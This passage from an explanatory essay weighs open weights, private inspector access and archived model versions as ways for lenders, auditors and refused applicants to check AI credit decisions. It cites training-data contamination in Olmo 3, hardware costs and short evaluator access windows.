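The best argument for openness is that people the vendor did not choose can check its work. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for one stage of Olmo 3's training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in a logic test on which Ai2 reported results. Ai2 has since corrected the error. Outsiders could not have searched the training data of a closed model, and they could at most have suspected a problem if Ai2 had published only the weights.

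The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, therefore distinguishes open weights from open-source AI. Open-source AI also requires the training code and the training data, or a full description of the data where the law prevents its release. A model can therefore qualify as open source even if its training data isn't available for a tool like OLMoTrace to search. The organisation names financial underwriting as a field in which weights alone are not enough, because accountability requires knowing how developers built the model. Regulation B and the GDPR, the laws in the earlier cases, require less, because they call for an account of the decision but not of the model's training.

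Running a large model is also expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight processors costing about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the time, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for GPT-4. Testing a refusal with 2,000 queries of 1,000 tokens each would have cost about $20 at that price, so $200,000 would have paid for tests of 10,000 refusals. A lender can spend less by renting hardware or choosing a smaller open model, but it still needs staff who can maintain the model. Few lenders are likely to employ the specialists needed to interpret activations.

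Open models are also somewhat less capable. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they trailed the best closed models by about four months. Fully open models may be further behind, since few developers publish their data. Wolfe writes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that Olmo 3 lags the top models and is valuable mainly for its transparency. Four months is a short delay for a lender, which needs a model to judge applications well rather than solve the hardest problems. The lender would have to compare candidate models on its own loans.

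Publishing weights creates a risk for lenders too. A dishonest broker could try thousands of phrasings of an application on a private copy of the model and submit the one most likely to win approval. The broker would not know the lender's prompt but could guess at it.

### Private access for inspectors

Auditors and supervisors could instead inspect a closed model through a controlled interface that keeps the weights on the vendor's servers. The other safeguards Charnock and colleagues describe are for dangerous-capability tests, but they would also suit a bank examiner reviewing lending. The vendor could show training records in a supervised room, give the examiner a temporary account that logs every action, and require a confidentiality agreement.

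These safeguards take up the vendor's staff time, and some information can still leak, since even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Secure enclaves are protected computing environments that let an outsider run an analysis without seeing the weights, but they still require all parties to be online at once. Outside evaluators often get only brief access. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it concretely.

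Private access protects trade secrets better than publication does, and it could include training data that a vendor has no right to publish. But only approved inspectors would have access. If the vendor selects them, the applicant has little reason to trust their findings. A supervisor with legal powers is more independent, though other researchers still couldn't repeat its work.

A refused applicant would benefit most from a condition that the vendor keep the old model available. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to models after newer versions replace them, so that others can repeat an evaluation. A lender's contract could require the vendor to provide this access for as long as applicants can complain. An examiner who could only query the old version would lose little, because access to a model's internals has seldom been better than well-designed queries for finding its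 faults.

The examiner would need some assurance that the stored model was the one used to refuse the applicant. If the lender had logged the probability of "decline" at the time, the vendor could run the saved prompt again and compare the two probabilities. Close matches on several hundred applications would be strong evidence that the model was the same, though a single match would prove little.
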